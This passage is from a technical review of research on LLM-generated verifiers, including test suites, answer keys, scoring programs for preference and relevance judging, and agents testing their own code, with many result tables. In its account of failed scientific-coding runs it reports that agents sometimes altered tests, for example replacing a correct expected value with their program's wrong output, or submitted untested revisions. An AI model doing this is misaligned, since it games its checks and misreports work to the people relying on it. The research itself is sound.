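Three models, from 3B to 14B, scored between 0.98 and 1.00. The 3B model had scored 0.26 when it listed the words and 0.60 when it judged them. It could evidently express the rules correctly but applied them badly, and Python applies them without error.

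This is encouraging for verifier programs, but the prompt had already stated the rule in English, so the model only had to translate it into code. Someone writing a test suite has to work out the right behaviour from a description and perhaps a few examples. Chen and colleagues did not test the intermediate case, in which a model must infer a simple rule from examples and then write it as code. AutoPyVerifier's development set poses a harder version of that problem.

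All of these results come from a single response without prior reasoning, and reasoning changes them considerably. Chen and colleagues enabled low-effort reasoning for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. The word lists are a subset of 120 items, and the suites cover 80 of the HumanEval+ problems.

| Task and model | Authoring F1, no reasoning | With reasoning | Gap to judging, no reasoning | With reasoning |
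|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, GPT-5.1 | 0.673 | 0.976 | 0.259 | 0.008 |
| Words, Opus 4.8 | 0.881 | 0.964 | 0.080 | 0.035 |
| Test suites, GPT-5.1 | 0.558 | 0.477 | 0.309 | 0.441 |
| Test suites, Opus 4.8 | 0.650 | 0.864 | 0.274 | 0.096 |

The gap almost disappears on the word lists, probably because the model can now check the words one by one before it answers. On test suites, the share of correct solutions accepted rose from 49% to 79% for Opus 4.8 but fell from 39% to 32% for GPT-5.1, a drop small enough to be noise. So the figure of 19% to 42% describes fairly small models that answer immediately, and it shouldn't be applied to current models that reason. But the GPT-5.1 result shows that reasoning alone doesn't reliably solve the problem, and the VerifierBench models rejected many valid outputs even though they could explore the environment and run code.

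Chen and colleagues also discuss a seemingly contrary result from Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, who found that models were better at writing test assertions than at deciding whether given assertions were correct. The two findings are compatible, because judging a solution is a different task from judging a test, and writing one correct assertion is much easier than writing a suite in which every assertion is correct. Konstantinou and colleagues' result does suggest that a model may be a poor reviewer of its own tests.

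### Why a missing answer is hard to notice

An answer key can contain a wrong answer or omit a right one. A reviewer who can recognise right answers will find every wrong one by reading the key, but to find an omission they have to think of the missing answer, which the person who wrote the key failed to do.

Chen and colleagues formalize this with a reviewer who can ask a perfect judge about any answer but has fewer questions than there are answers outside the key. At least one of those answers goes unexamined, and the reviewer would see the same evidence whether or not it was acceptable. Knowing how many acceptable answers exist would help. If there should be ten and the key has eight, the reviewer knows the key is incomplete but still has to find what is missing.

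To measure the effect, the researchers took 240 correct lists of synonyms and either added two wrong words or removed two right ones, then asked models to repair the lists.

| Reviewer | Added wrong words found | Missing words found | Words wrongly added to a correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also added far more words to lists that needed none.

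In a re-test on the word lists, GPT-5.1 was given all 15 candidates and the rule. It found 94% of the wrong inclusions and 64% of the omissions, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct lists and added words to 54%. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues conclude that it detected omissions hardly better than chance. The subtraction is probably too harsh, because adding some unneeded word is much easier than naming a particular missing word by luck. Still, even before the correction, GPT-5.1 found omissions less often than wrong inclusions. The formal argument can't explain this, since every missing word was among the candidates GPT-5.1 was given.

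The argument needs some adjustment for verifier programs, because a condition that wrongly rejects valid outputs is a line of code that a reviewer can question, such as the requirement that malformed strings produce an error. The code doesn't show which valid solution would fail the condition, so the reviewer must either imagine one or ask where the task requires the condition. Chen and colleagues restrict their findings about review to lists.

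They also report on a school assessment service they ran, in which ten models wrote 43,227 scored items. Some were fill-in questions, whose keys must list every acceptable answer. A commercial AI evaluator attributed 316 of the failures on these questions to missing answers and 33 to wrong answers in the key. An automatic review had already gone over the keys, and from one round to the next, wrong answers became fewer and omissions more frequent. This pattern fits the experiments, but the labels are unreliable. When the evaluator graded the same fill-in items again, it repeated only 25% of its failing verdicts. Nobody independently checked the ratio of about ten omissions to one wrong answer, so it is at best a rough guide to which error is more common.

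### What an incomplete key costs in training

Chen and colleagues tested whether such keys do harm when used as a reward. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the keys. The researchers then used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one rewarded with the generated keys and the other with the reference keys. In the synonym task, the model had to name one word with a given meaning. In the number task, it had to name a number between 1 and 100 that satisfied a rule, and it was tested on 60 rules that were not in the training data. The table shows the share of valid answers, averaged over six runs.

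| Reward | Synonyms | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 88.8% |
| Generated keys | 72.6% | 95.3% |
| Reference keys | 91.1% | 97.2% |

The generated keys improved the policy in both tasks, but less than the reference keys did. The gap was 18.5 points for synonyms and 1.9 for numbers, and the reference keys did better in all six pairs of runs for each task. The generated keys contained 93% of the valid numbers but only 51% of the valid synonyms.

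The 18.5-point figure probably overstates the loss. WordNet supplied both the reference keys and the final test, so a policy that learned a real synonym missing from WordNet lost marks for it. The number task doesn't have this bias and gives a better estimate, but its keys were nearly complete, so it provides little evidence about the effect of very incomplete keys.

Omissions also seem to have done less damage than their number suggests. The untrained policy mostly named common synonyms, and the keys left out only about 11% of its valid answers. Of the answers that the keys rewarded, 26% were invalid according to WordNet. Chen and colleagues had predicted that training would eliminate valid answers missing from the key, but this didn't happen in runs of this length. A stronger policy, Qwen2.5-72B, got worse when trained on the same keys, falling from 74.0% to 70.1%. It reached 96.6% when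 trained on the reference keys.

### Probes and repairs

The all-or-nothing pattern in the test suites suggests a simple filter that runs one known-correct solution and discards any suite that rejects it. Chen and colleagues tried this with the reference solutions for HumanEval+.

| Author of the suites | False rejections before | After | Suites kept | Wrong solutions that kept suites reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
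| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 4% | 35% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 5% | 20% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71% | 3% | 27% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 1% | 39% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0% | 13% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 0% | 5% | 54% |

One probe is enough here, and using two or three made no real difference. But the filter leaves most problems without a test suite. It also can't detect lenient suites, and a quarter of the Mistral suites that passed it accepted every solution.

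Many of the discarded suites can easily be repaired. Most fail because of a wrong expected value, so Chen and colleagues ran the reference solution on the same input and replaced the expected value with its output. They deleted no assertions, so a suite couldn't pass by becoming empty, and they measured each suite's errors on solutions not used in the repair. The share of Qwen2.5-14B's suites that passed the probe rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites still rejected 95% of wrong solutions, while false rejections rose only from 1% to 4%. The repair helped weaker models more, increasing the number of usable suites 3.3-fold for Qwen2.5-14B and 10.6-fold for Mistral-7B. Some of Mistral-7B's suites had accepted every solution, but none did after the repair.

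So the models are good at choosing inputs that expose bugs but bad at calculating what a correct program should return. This supports the usual practice in programming contests of handling the two tasks separately. The suites that still failed all required an error that the description never mentions, so correcting the expected values couldn't fix them. Removing these requirements as well would have raised the share of usable suites to 82%.

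Both remedies look somewhat better than they are, because Qwen models wrote the solutions used to measure false rejections. When the correct solutions came from three other model families, the false rejection rate of the filtered Qwen2.5-14B suites rose from 1% to 6%. For repaired suites, the rates were 8% for Qwen2.5-14B, 12% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16% for Mistral-7B. Some tests evidently depend on incidental features of one way of writing the program. The problem would probably be worse for agent tasks, where valid solutions differ more.

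### When nobody has a correct solution

A developer who already has a correct solution to every task may have little need for generated verifiers. A developer without these solutions can try using the model itself instead. Chen and colleagues had models list answers ten times, combined the lists, and had the models judge each answer. This produced no consistent improvement, even though the models are better at judging answers than listing them. The combined lists contained at most 55% of the right answers. The models were also much worse at judging their own wrong answers, which tend to be close to correct, than at judging wrong answers the researchers had chosen.

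Self-Challenging Agents (Zhou et al.), the method behind the airline example, has the model test the verifier by writing one example solution and three failure cases, such as an exchange that uses the wrong payment card. If the verifier rejects the solution or accepts a failure case, the model receives the error message and can revise the task.

About one proposal in twenty survived all the checks, and the failure cases were needed to remove verifiers that were too lenient. The checks can also narrow the range of tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, example solutions were more uniform in length among the surviving tasks than among all the proposals, while the tasks from the larger Llama-3.1-70B kept their variety.

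Zhou and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 of its own tasks and tested it on the original benchmarks. They compared it with PAE, an earlier method in which the model proposes tasks without exploring and later judges its own attempts. The figures are first-attempt success rates.

| Environment | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
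| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average success rate almost doubled without any human-written training tasks. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the verifiers, because the two methods differ in how they explore, write tasks and judge attempts. Web browsing contributed more than half of the gain. In the two customer-service environments, where a verifier has to inspect a database, the gains were only 4.1 and 1.7 points. Zhou and colleagues compared the versions of their filter only by labelling attempts, so it is unknown whether the failure cases led to a better policy.

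A second experiment casts some doubt on the value of the verifiers' verdicts. Llama-3.1-70B attempted the generated tasks, and the 8B model was trained on its attempts. Training on all of them raised the 8B model's average success rate to 32.2%, while training on only those the verifiers accepted raised it to 27.8%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a weak student can learn from a strong model's failures. The smaller training set and wrongly rejected attempts may also have contributed to the gap.

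In the calculation environment, Zhou and colleagues compared the generated tasks with 800 that they had prepared more carefully. For these 800, they wrote the initial examples themselves, used agreement among repeated answers as the reference, and inspected the results. Training on the 800 tasks worked better than training on the generated ones.

Self-written probes aren't independent checks, because the same model writes the instruction, the verifier and the example solution. If the model misunderstands what an exchange requires, it can build that misunderstanding into all three, and every check will pass. The filter is useful for confirming that the parts agree with each other, but it doesn't establish that the solution is correct.

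### Agents that check their own work

Agents face the same problem in ordinary use, when they write a solution and then test it themselves. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how well this self-testing works for ten agents, each of which attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. In each record, three LLM judges located the moment when the agent first had a complete solution and noted what its next checks showed. The researchers then repeated the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the official evaluator to determine whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it.

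In one task, a GLM-5.2 agent had to complete a formal proof that $n + m = m + n$. It filled in the missing steps and ran the proof checker, which reported an error. The official evaluator also rejected this version. The agent noticed that it had applied one step in the wrong direction and corrected it, and the checker then accepted the proof.

Agents almost always checked their work, in 99.5% of the cases where they had a complete solution. The results of the checks were less good:

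| Agent | First solution correct | Wrong first solutions detected | Solutions that passed the agent's checks and were correct | Detected errors repaired | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Average of ten agents | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

Of the solutions in which an agent reported an error, 93% were wrong, but only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. The precision formula from the theory section explains the second figure. With 32% of first solutions correct, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 39%, it gives a precision of about 52%. The strongest agents tended to miss a larger share of their own errors, probably because the errors they still make are subtler.

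These checks are too lenient, whereas the generated test suites and many of VerifierBench's programs were too strict. This is probably because the agent is testing its own solution. If it adds a requirement that isn't in the task, its solution will usually meet that requirement, so the check passes and nobody notices that other valid solutions would fail. If it misreads the task, its solution and its check may contain the same mistake, and the check will pass again. The TPR of 90% therefore does not show that these checks would accept correct solutions written by someone else.

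Luo and colleagues rely on LLM judges to read the records. On 20 records with human-corrected labels, the judges got all the labels right 77% to 87% of the time. The researchers reconstructed and evaluated 98% of the solutions they attempted, so the correctness figures are more reliable than the labels for what each check found.

They also trained three smaller models to check and repair solutions. Each smaller model wrote a solution, GLM-5.2 took over to test and fix it, and the smaller model then learned from GLM-5.2's part. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 46% to 63%, compared with 55% when it learned from GLM-5.2's complete attempts at the same tasks. The trained models' first solutions also improved, so the gain did not come only from better checking.

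Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure behaves by dividing it into small pieces. To study why agents miss errors, they examined 249 runs in which an agent tested and submitted a program that then failed the official evaluation. LLM judges sorted the weaknesses in the agents' tests into six categories, and one run could belong to several.

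| Weakness | Share of runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few cases | 73.1% | Tests a solver only on a perfect cube, and it fails on a distorted shape |
| Tests check only general properties | 70.3% | Checks that a matrix is symmetric, which a wrong solver can also satisfy |
| Solution and test share an unvalidated assumption or error | 28.5% | Misreads a material parameter in both |
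| Agent changes the test or explains the failure away | 12.0% | Replaces a correct expected stress with the program's wrong output |
| Agent changes the program after testing | 6.0% | Submits an untested revision |
| Test is too loose to fail | 4.4% | Allows an error larger than the expected result |

The 28.5% figure is direct evidence that self-written probes are weak. When Kimi K3 misread the material parameter, it also calculated its tests' expected results from that misreading. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five official checks. It would also have passed any further tests based on the same misreading.

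The 28.5% applies only to failed submissions, so it doesn't measure how often agents overall make the same error in both solution and test. Assigning the categories also took a good deal of judgment. The three LLM judges disagreed about at least one label in 145 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model made the final decision in those cases. The sample contains no correct submissions, so it can't show how often agents' tests reject correct programs.

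Hamdi and colleagues separately asked 15 models to write tests without running any code. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program assigned to it. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 82.6% of its tests succeeding. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. A model's ability to solve a type of task is therefore a poor guide to whether it can write the verifier.

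The researchers then divided the work between two agents: a coder, which writes the program, and a tester, which writes the tests and decides when to submit. The tester reads the same task description but can't see the coder's source code or conversation. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1's first program matched a known exact solution to within about $10^{-11}$, but it failed several tests when GPT-6 Astra, as the tester, tried other loads and shapes. One test moved the whole boundary by the same amount. The interior points should all have moved equally, but they didn't. This failure led the coder to find a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests and the official evaluation.

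The estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8% when Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it. It was 68.8% for Astra alone and 79.4% for Fable alone, but each wrote its programs in a single response and could not run or revise them. Hamdi and colleagues did not test either model as a single agent with the same budget, so part of the gain may come from running and revising code rather than from having a separate tester.

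## Comparison with human labels: programs that judge relevance and quality

A finite element program's results are right or wrong, whether or not the agent's own tests catch the errors. Other objectives exist only as human judgement. A search result is relevant if a trained assessor thinks it answers the question, and one chat response is better than another if people prefer it. These objectives have no reference solution to run, and careful people disagree about them, so no program can match everyone's judgement. The programs in this section mostly return a score or grade, which developers use to compare two outputs or rank many.

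### PAJAMA: a committee of scoring programs

PAJAMA decides which of two responses to a request is better. For the original system, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o write 52 scoring programs around six criteria, such as readability and factuality, and every program had to vote for one of the responses. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, revised it. Like SPADE, the new version writes too many functions and then selects among them:

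1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 programs. Each prompt contains one of ten rubrics, such as completeness or logical coherence, and ten labelled examples. A program reads the request and one response and returns a number.
2. The system rescales each program's scores to between 0 and 1 and subtracts the second response's score from the first's. If the difference $d$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the program votes for the first response. If $d$ is below $-\tau$, it votes for the second. Otherwise it abstains. Each program gets the threshold, between 0 and 0.14, that works best on up to 500 labelled pairs.
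3. The system discards programs that are right less than half the time on those pairs and keeps the best of the rest, between 8 and 21 per dataset.
4. A weak-supervision model combines the votes. It estimates each program's accuracy from how often the program agrees with the others, and gives accurate programs more weight.
5. If the combined vote is close, the system can pass the pair to an LLM judge.

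The fourth step assumes that programs which are usually right will usually agree, but programs that share a bias also agree. If most programs in the committee reward length, the model may overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

Without the LLM judge, the programs chose the labelled winner in 78.11% of 17,594 pairs from five datasets. The best judge, the open model Qwen2.5-14B, scored 87.77%, nearly ten points higher. Huang and colleagues report 87.68% for GPT-4.1 and 85.72% for GPT-5 with reasoning, although they call the latter the strongest proprietary judge.

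GPT-4 labeled more than half of the pairs, so these averages reflect human preferences less than they appear to. The next table groups the results by label source and weights each dataset by its size.

| Source of the labels | Pairs | PAJAMA | GPT-5 with reasoning | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10,000 | 85.0 | 95.8 | 97.4 |
| People and models | 5,000 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| People only | 2,594 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 77.1 |

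PAJAMA agrees with purely human labels about 72% of the time, and the gap between it and GPT-4.1 narrows from 12 points to 5 or 6 on these labels. These figures describe the clearer cases, because Huang and colleagues removed ties and pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed.

The programs judge 439 pairs a second on an ordinary processor, 47 times as fast as OLMo-2-13B, an open model with similar accuracy, on a graphics card. The fairer comparison is with Gemma-4-E2B, a smaller model that is just as accurate and judges 43 pairs a second, about a tenth as many as the programs. Passing close votes to an LLM improves accuracy most when the LLM is weak. OLMo-2-7B alone scores 75.0%, but the combination reaches 80.0% when OLMo judges only a third of the pairs. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy keeps rising as the LLM judges more pairs, so adding the programs saves time but is never more accurate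 than using Qwen alone.

### Which features carry the score

The rubrics steer the programs towards features that code can count: words shared with the request, sentence length, variety of vocabulary, headings and lists, names and numbers, and hedging words such as "likely". The rubric for factual accuracy uses signs of reliability, such as citations and dates, but a program that follows it can't check whether a date is right.

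Bias tests give some idea of how much these features matter. Huang and colleagues took pairs of responses of equal quality and changed one without improving it, by adding decorative formatting, fake references, gendered phrasing or padding. In a fifth test, they swapped the order of the responses. On average PAJAMA changed its verdict in 12.1% of cases, less often than any of the nine LLM judges. But it scores each response separately, so swapping the order can't affect it. On the other four tests it averaged 15.1%, and six of the LLM judges changed their verdicts less often, though one of them, OLMo-2-13B, looks stable mainly because it nearly always picks the response in the same position. Formatting changed PAJAMA's verdict in 23.1% of cases, more than for any LLM judge.

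Because the programs are readable, Huang and colleagues were able to have a coding agent remove the bonuses for lists and headings. Formatting then changed the verdict in only 13.7% of cases, although the formatted response won slightly more often than before (53% against 49%). They report no accuracy figures for the edited programs, so it is unclear whether the bonuses had helped the programs agree with people. They also don't compare PAJAMA with a one-line rule that prefers the longer response, which would be a useful baseline.

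Huang and colleagues also trained a small reward model on 20,000 pairs labelled either by PAJAMA or by GPT-4. They tested it on RewardBench, where a random choice scores 50%.

| Training pairs | Labels | Cost of labels | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $364 | 68.4 | 38.8 | 55.7 | 46.0 | 52.2 |
| Prometheus | PAJAMA | $7 | 79.3 | 30.0 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 55.8 |
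| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 65.1 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| JudgeLM | PAJAMA | $6 | 67.9 | 44.5 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 61.6 |

PAJAMA's labels gave a higher average than GPT-4's at about a fiftieth of the cost, but all four reward models are weak. Every model did worse than chance on Chat Hard, which includes pairs in which the worse response looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. On one group of such pairs, the Prometheus model trained on PAJAMA's labels chose correctly 15% of the time, compared with 40% for the one trained on GPT-4's labels. With the JudgeLM pairs, PAJAMA's labels did better on the same group. The 2025 version showed a small gain on Chat Hard with Prometheus and large losses in Chat and Reasoning, so the pattern of gains and losses is not stable.

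### ExecRubrics: human criteria turned into code

Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, start from criteria written by people and have a model turn each one into a Python function. A response's total is the sum of the function scores, and the response with the higher total wins. The code that GPT-5.5 wrote for the cogency of an argument shows what such a function measures. In outline:

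```
if word_count >= 40:              score += 1
if any(CONCLUSION_WORDS in text): score += 2   # "therefore", "so"
if count(PREMISE_WORDS) >= 2:     score += 2   # "because", "as"
if count(LINKING_WORDS) >= 2:     score += 2   # "thus", "since"
if any(EVIDENCE_WORDS in text):   score += 1   # "study", "data"
if any(CONTRAST_WORDS in text):   score += 1   # "however", "but"
if overlap_with_question >= 0.35: score += 1
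```

The function can give an argument all ten points even if its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. It also matches keywords inside longer words, so it counts "person" as a sign of a conclusion because "person" contains "so", and "was" as a sign of a premise because "was" contains "as". Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.6's function for medical accuracy rewards disclaimers and advice to see a doctor but doesn't check any medical facts.

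Three models each wrote three versions of their programs: one in plain Python, one with two common language-processing libraries, and one with specialised tools such as a detector of medical warning signs. Each cell for the programs gives the percentage of pairs that each version judged correctly, in that order.

| Evaluator | Health answers (255 pairs) | Helpfulness (300) | Argument quality (94) |
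|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judging directly | 64 | 79 | 90 |
| Human-written rubrics, applied by Qwen3-30B | 52 | 62 | 76 |
| Programs by GPT-5.5 | 53 / 52 / 48 | 64 / 74 / 66 | 81 / 80 / 82 |
| Programs by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 / 43 / 52 | 75 / 58 / 59 | 82 / 70 / 87 |
| Programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 / 51 / 42 | 65 / 63 / 70 | 76 / 67 / 91 |

Dhole and colleagues emphasise that the best program beats the human-written rubrics on every benchmark, but this compares the best of nine results with a single baseline. On health answers, only one of the nine beats the rubrics, by one point, and six do worse. The specialised tools improved on plain Python in seven of nine cases, but the common libraries did so in only two.

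The baseline also depends heavily on how the judge applies the rubrics. On argument quality, Qwen3-14B scored 65% when it marked each criterion as met or not met, and 90% when it gave each a mark from 1 to 10. The yes-or-no version produced 17 ties, which count as errors. With marks from 1 to 10, the human-written rubrics come within a percentage point of the best program.

In the health test, physicians wrote the preferred answers, and a model wrote the others by following rubrics meant for different questions. The programs did no better than chance at picking the preferred answers, and three did clearly worse, even though answers aimed at the wrong criteria should miss the point of the question and be easier to reject. One plausible reason is that the model's answers were longer, better organised and fuller of caveats than the physicians', and the programs reward those features. The test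 therefore mixes up the quality of an answer with who wrote it.

### Revising the verifier while the agent works

A program can avoid word lists if a language model scores the criteria and the code only combines the scores. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (a different team from the one that trained test writers in two stages). Their agent works through a series of open-ended tasks, such as writing stories. For each task, the agent drafts a response, the verifier identifies the weakest criterion, and the agent makes one repair. The repaired version replaces the draft only if its score is more than 0.01 higher. An accepted repair can also add a short piece of advice to the agent's memory, so a bad verdict can affect later tasks.

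The system revises its verifier on a schedule rather than when it detects an error. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, it revises the verifier after tasks 128 and 256. A model proposes each new version from statistics computed without labels, such as how often the old verifier accepted repairs and which criteria scored lowest.

The system compares the old and new versions on pairs made from a response and a damaged copy. The damage might be two missing sentences, an unsupported claim or an irrelevant passage. To replace the old verifier, the new one must meet three conditions:

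- It does better on the kind of damage it detects least well.
- On pairs held out from selection, it wins more often than it loses against the old verifier.
- Its accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points on any kind of damage.

In two verifier revisions on story-writing tasks, accuracy on the hardest kind of damage rose from 38% and 46% to 100%. This is weak evidence that the verifiers improved, because the system selects them by this measure. The new verifiers also increased the benefit from choosing between responses by 10.2 and 4.7 percentage points on held-out pairs of ordinary responses, which is more independent evidence.

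The other evidence is more about the whole system than the revisions. Qwen3.5-397B, a large model acting as judge, preferred the system's responses to unaided ones 59.0% of the time with a small agent and 57.2% with a larger one. On Arena-Hard the figure was 58.3%, or 56.6% when the verifier never changed, a difference of eight or nine tasks out of 500. The same judge approved 73 of the 94 repairs that an updated verifier accepted and opposed only 7, but Xu and colleagues give no matching count for the old verifier.

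The judge isn't fully independent either. It belongs to the same family as the model that scores the criteria, and for the larger agent it also wrote the comparison answers that the system used to derive some of its criteria. The average score on three objectively scored benchmarks, which avoid this problem, rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. No people compared the open-ended responses, and Xu and colleagues call for more varied evaluators, including humans.

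### ExecJudges: three programs for each search topic

In the TREC test collections, trained assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, grade the documents that many search systems return for each query, called a topic. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) test ExecJudges, which has Claude Opus 5.5 write three programs for each topic. The model receives the query, the official grading guidelines, graded examples from other topics and five ungraded passages.

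For passages graded from 0 to 3, each program answers four yes-or-no questions: is the passage on the subject, does it contain some answer, is the answer exact, and is the passage dedicated to the query? A fixed formula outside the program then sets the grade:

$$g(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{not on the subject} \\ 1 & \text{on the subject, no answer} \\ 3 & \text{exact answer and dedicated} \\ 2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

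The final label is the average of the three grades, rounded down. A passage therefore gets a 3 only if all three programs give it a 3.

One query asks when the Salvation Army was founded. The first program searches for the name, then for a sentence that contains both a word for founding and the year 1865 or 1878. One passage says William Booth founded the organisation in London's East End in 1865. All three programs give it a 3, as did the NIST assessor. Another passage mentions 1878, but only as the year the name "The Salvation Army" came into use. The programs give it 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. Rounding down gives 0, which matches the assessor's grade, whereas rounding to the nearest grade would give 1.

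Agichtein and colleagues chose to round down because single programs graded too high on the early collections. On two later collections, Robust04 and TREC-COVID, the programs were neutral or graded too low, and ordinary rounding would have worked better.

The next table gives agreement with NIST's grades as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It penalises large errors more than small ones. The DL collections contain short passages, Robust04 contains news articles, and TREC-COVID contains scientific abstracts. The Sonnet columns give the agreement for Claude Sonnet 5.5 used as an LLM judge with the same information.

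| Collection | ExecJudges | Sonnet | ExecJudges, 16 labels | Sonnet, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| DL 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| DL 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| DL 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| DL 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust04 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Without labels for the topic, the programs roughly match the LLM judge on the first four collections and fall behind it on the other three. Sixteen labels per topic raise alpha by 0.10 to 0.17 on DL 2019 to 2021, and more than half of that gain comes from the first four labels.

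This gain is a best case, because the researchers used the assessors' grades to pick examples of every grade. A real assessor would have to choose passages before grading them. Labelling the top three passages in a standard keyword ranking changed alpha by at most 0.03, and even 64 labels chosen that way helped less than 16 chosen by grade.

Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per topic, after which grading is free. The programs become cheaper than the LLM judge only when a topic has more than about 200 to 350 documents. For the passages in the DL tests, the judge cost less, at $0.05 to $0.09 per topic.

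A typical program has about 70 lines and mostly looks for words and phrases. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". The assessor gave a 2 to a passage that explains the idea without using any of these terms, but every program gave it a 0. On DL 2019 and 2020, more than a quarter of the passages with the top human grade got a 0.

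Agichtein and colleagues also tried to repair the programs by showing the model their errors on the 16 labelled passages. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but agreement on other passages barely changed. AutoPyVerifier's search could likewise fit the examples it uses without improving results on others.

### The human ceiling

Whether an alpha of 0.6 is good depends on how well a second assessor agrees with the first on the same passages. None of these works measures this agreement for its own test items, but results on MultiPref give indirect evidence. The label there is the majority vote of four annotators, and PAJAMA scores 72% while the best of 22 LLM judges scores 77%. If disagreement among people also limits the LLM judges, PAJAMA may be closer to the highest achievable score than 72% suggests.

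For DL 2020, Agichtein and colleagues cite classifiers trained on 64 human labels per topic. These reach an alpha of 0.81 on the simpler question of whether a passage is relevant at all. ExecJudges reaches 0.67 with 16 labels, and the Sonnet judge reaches 0.56 with none. The 0.81 is somewhat inflated because the share of relevant passages varies greatly between topics. On topics with many relevant passages, alpha falls to 0.68. Still, an assessor's own labels evidently contain a lot of information that the guidelines don't.

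Some of that information is specific to the assessor. For a query about what a family advocate does, the assessor marked passages about victim advocates and nurse advocates as relevant. Another assessor might reasonably have judged them differently. Programs developed with these labels also accepted passages about other kinds of advocate. Once a program agrees with an assessor more than people agree with each other, further agreement may only mean that it reproduces that assessor's habits.

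### Ranking the best outputs

Researchers mainly use relevance grades to rank search systems. Agichtein and colleagues used the programs' grades to score the systems that took part in DL 2019 to 2022, then compared the ranking with NIST's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.87 to 0.91 without labels and 0.93 to 0.94 with 16 labels per topic, which researchers usually consider good enough to compare systems.

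On DL 2022, tau without labels fell from 0.88 to 0.24 when only the ten best systems were compared. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so the programs ordered about 28 pairs correctly and 17 wrongly, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. With 16 labels per topic, tau rose to 0.69, or 38 correct pairs. The results vary a lot by year. On DL 2021, tau for the top ten was 0.86 without labels.

The overall figure can hide this because it mostly reflects easy comparisons. Sixty systems form 1,770 pairs, of which only 45 lie within the top ten. The best systems also tend to be close together. If the programs' estimate of each system's quality has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, they order two systems that differ by $\Delta$ correctly with probability

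$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.02$, a gap of 0.10 gives the right order more than 99.9% of the time, and a gap of 0.01 only 64% of the time. The same applies to responses: a program that reliably separates good ones from bad ones may be little help in choosing the best of several good ones.

Errors that favour one kind of output distort system rankings even more. As a baseline, Agichtein and colleagues graded passages by a standard keyword score. On DL 2019 these grades had an alpha of 0.15, slightly better than chance, but the resulting system ranking had a tau of −0.56, because the grades favoured the passages that keyword-based systems retrieve. A simple measure of similarity in meaning had an alpha of only 0.38 on the same collection but a tau of 0.87. ExecJudges also relies on words and phrases, so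 it could rank a system that finds good paraphrases below one that merely repeats the query.

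## Training experiments: what a model learns from a flawed verifier

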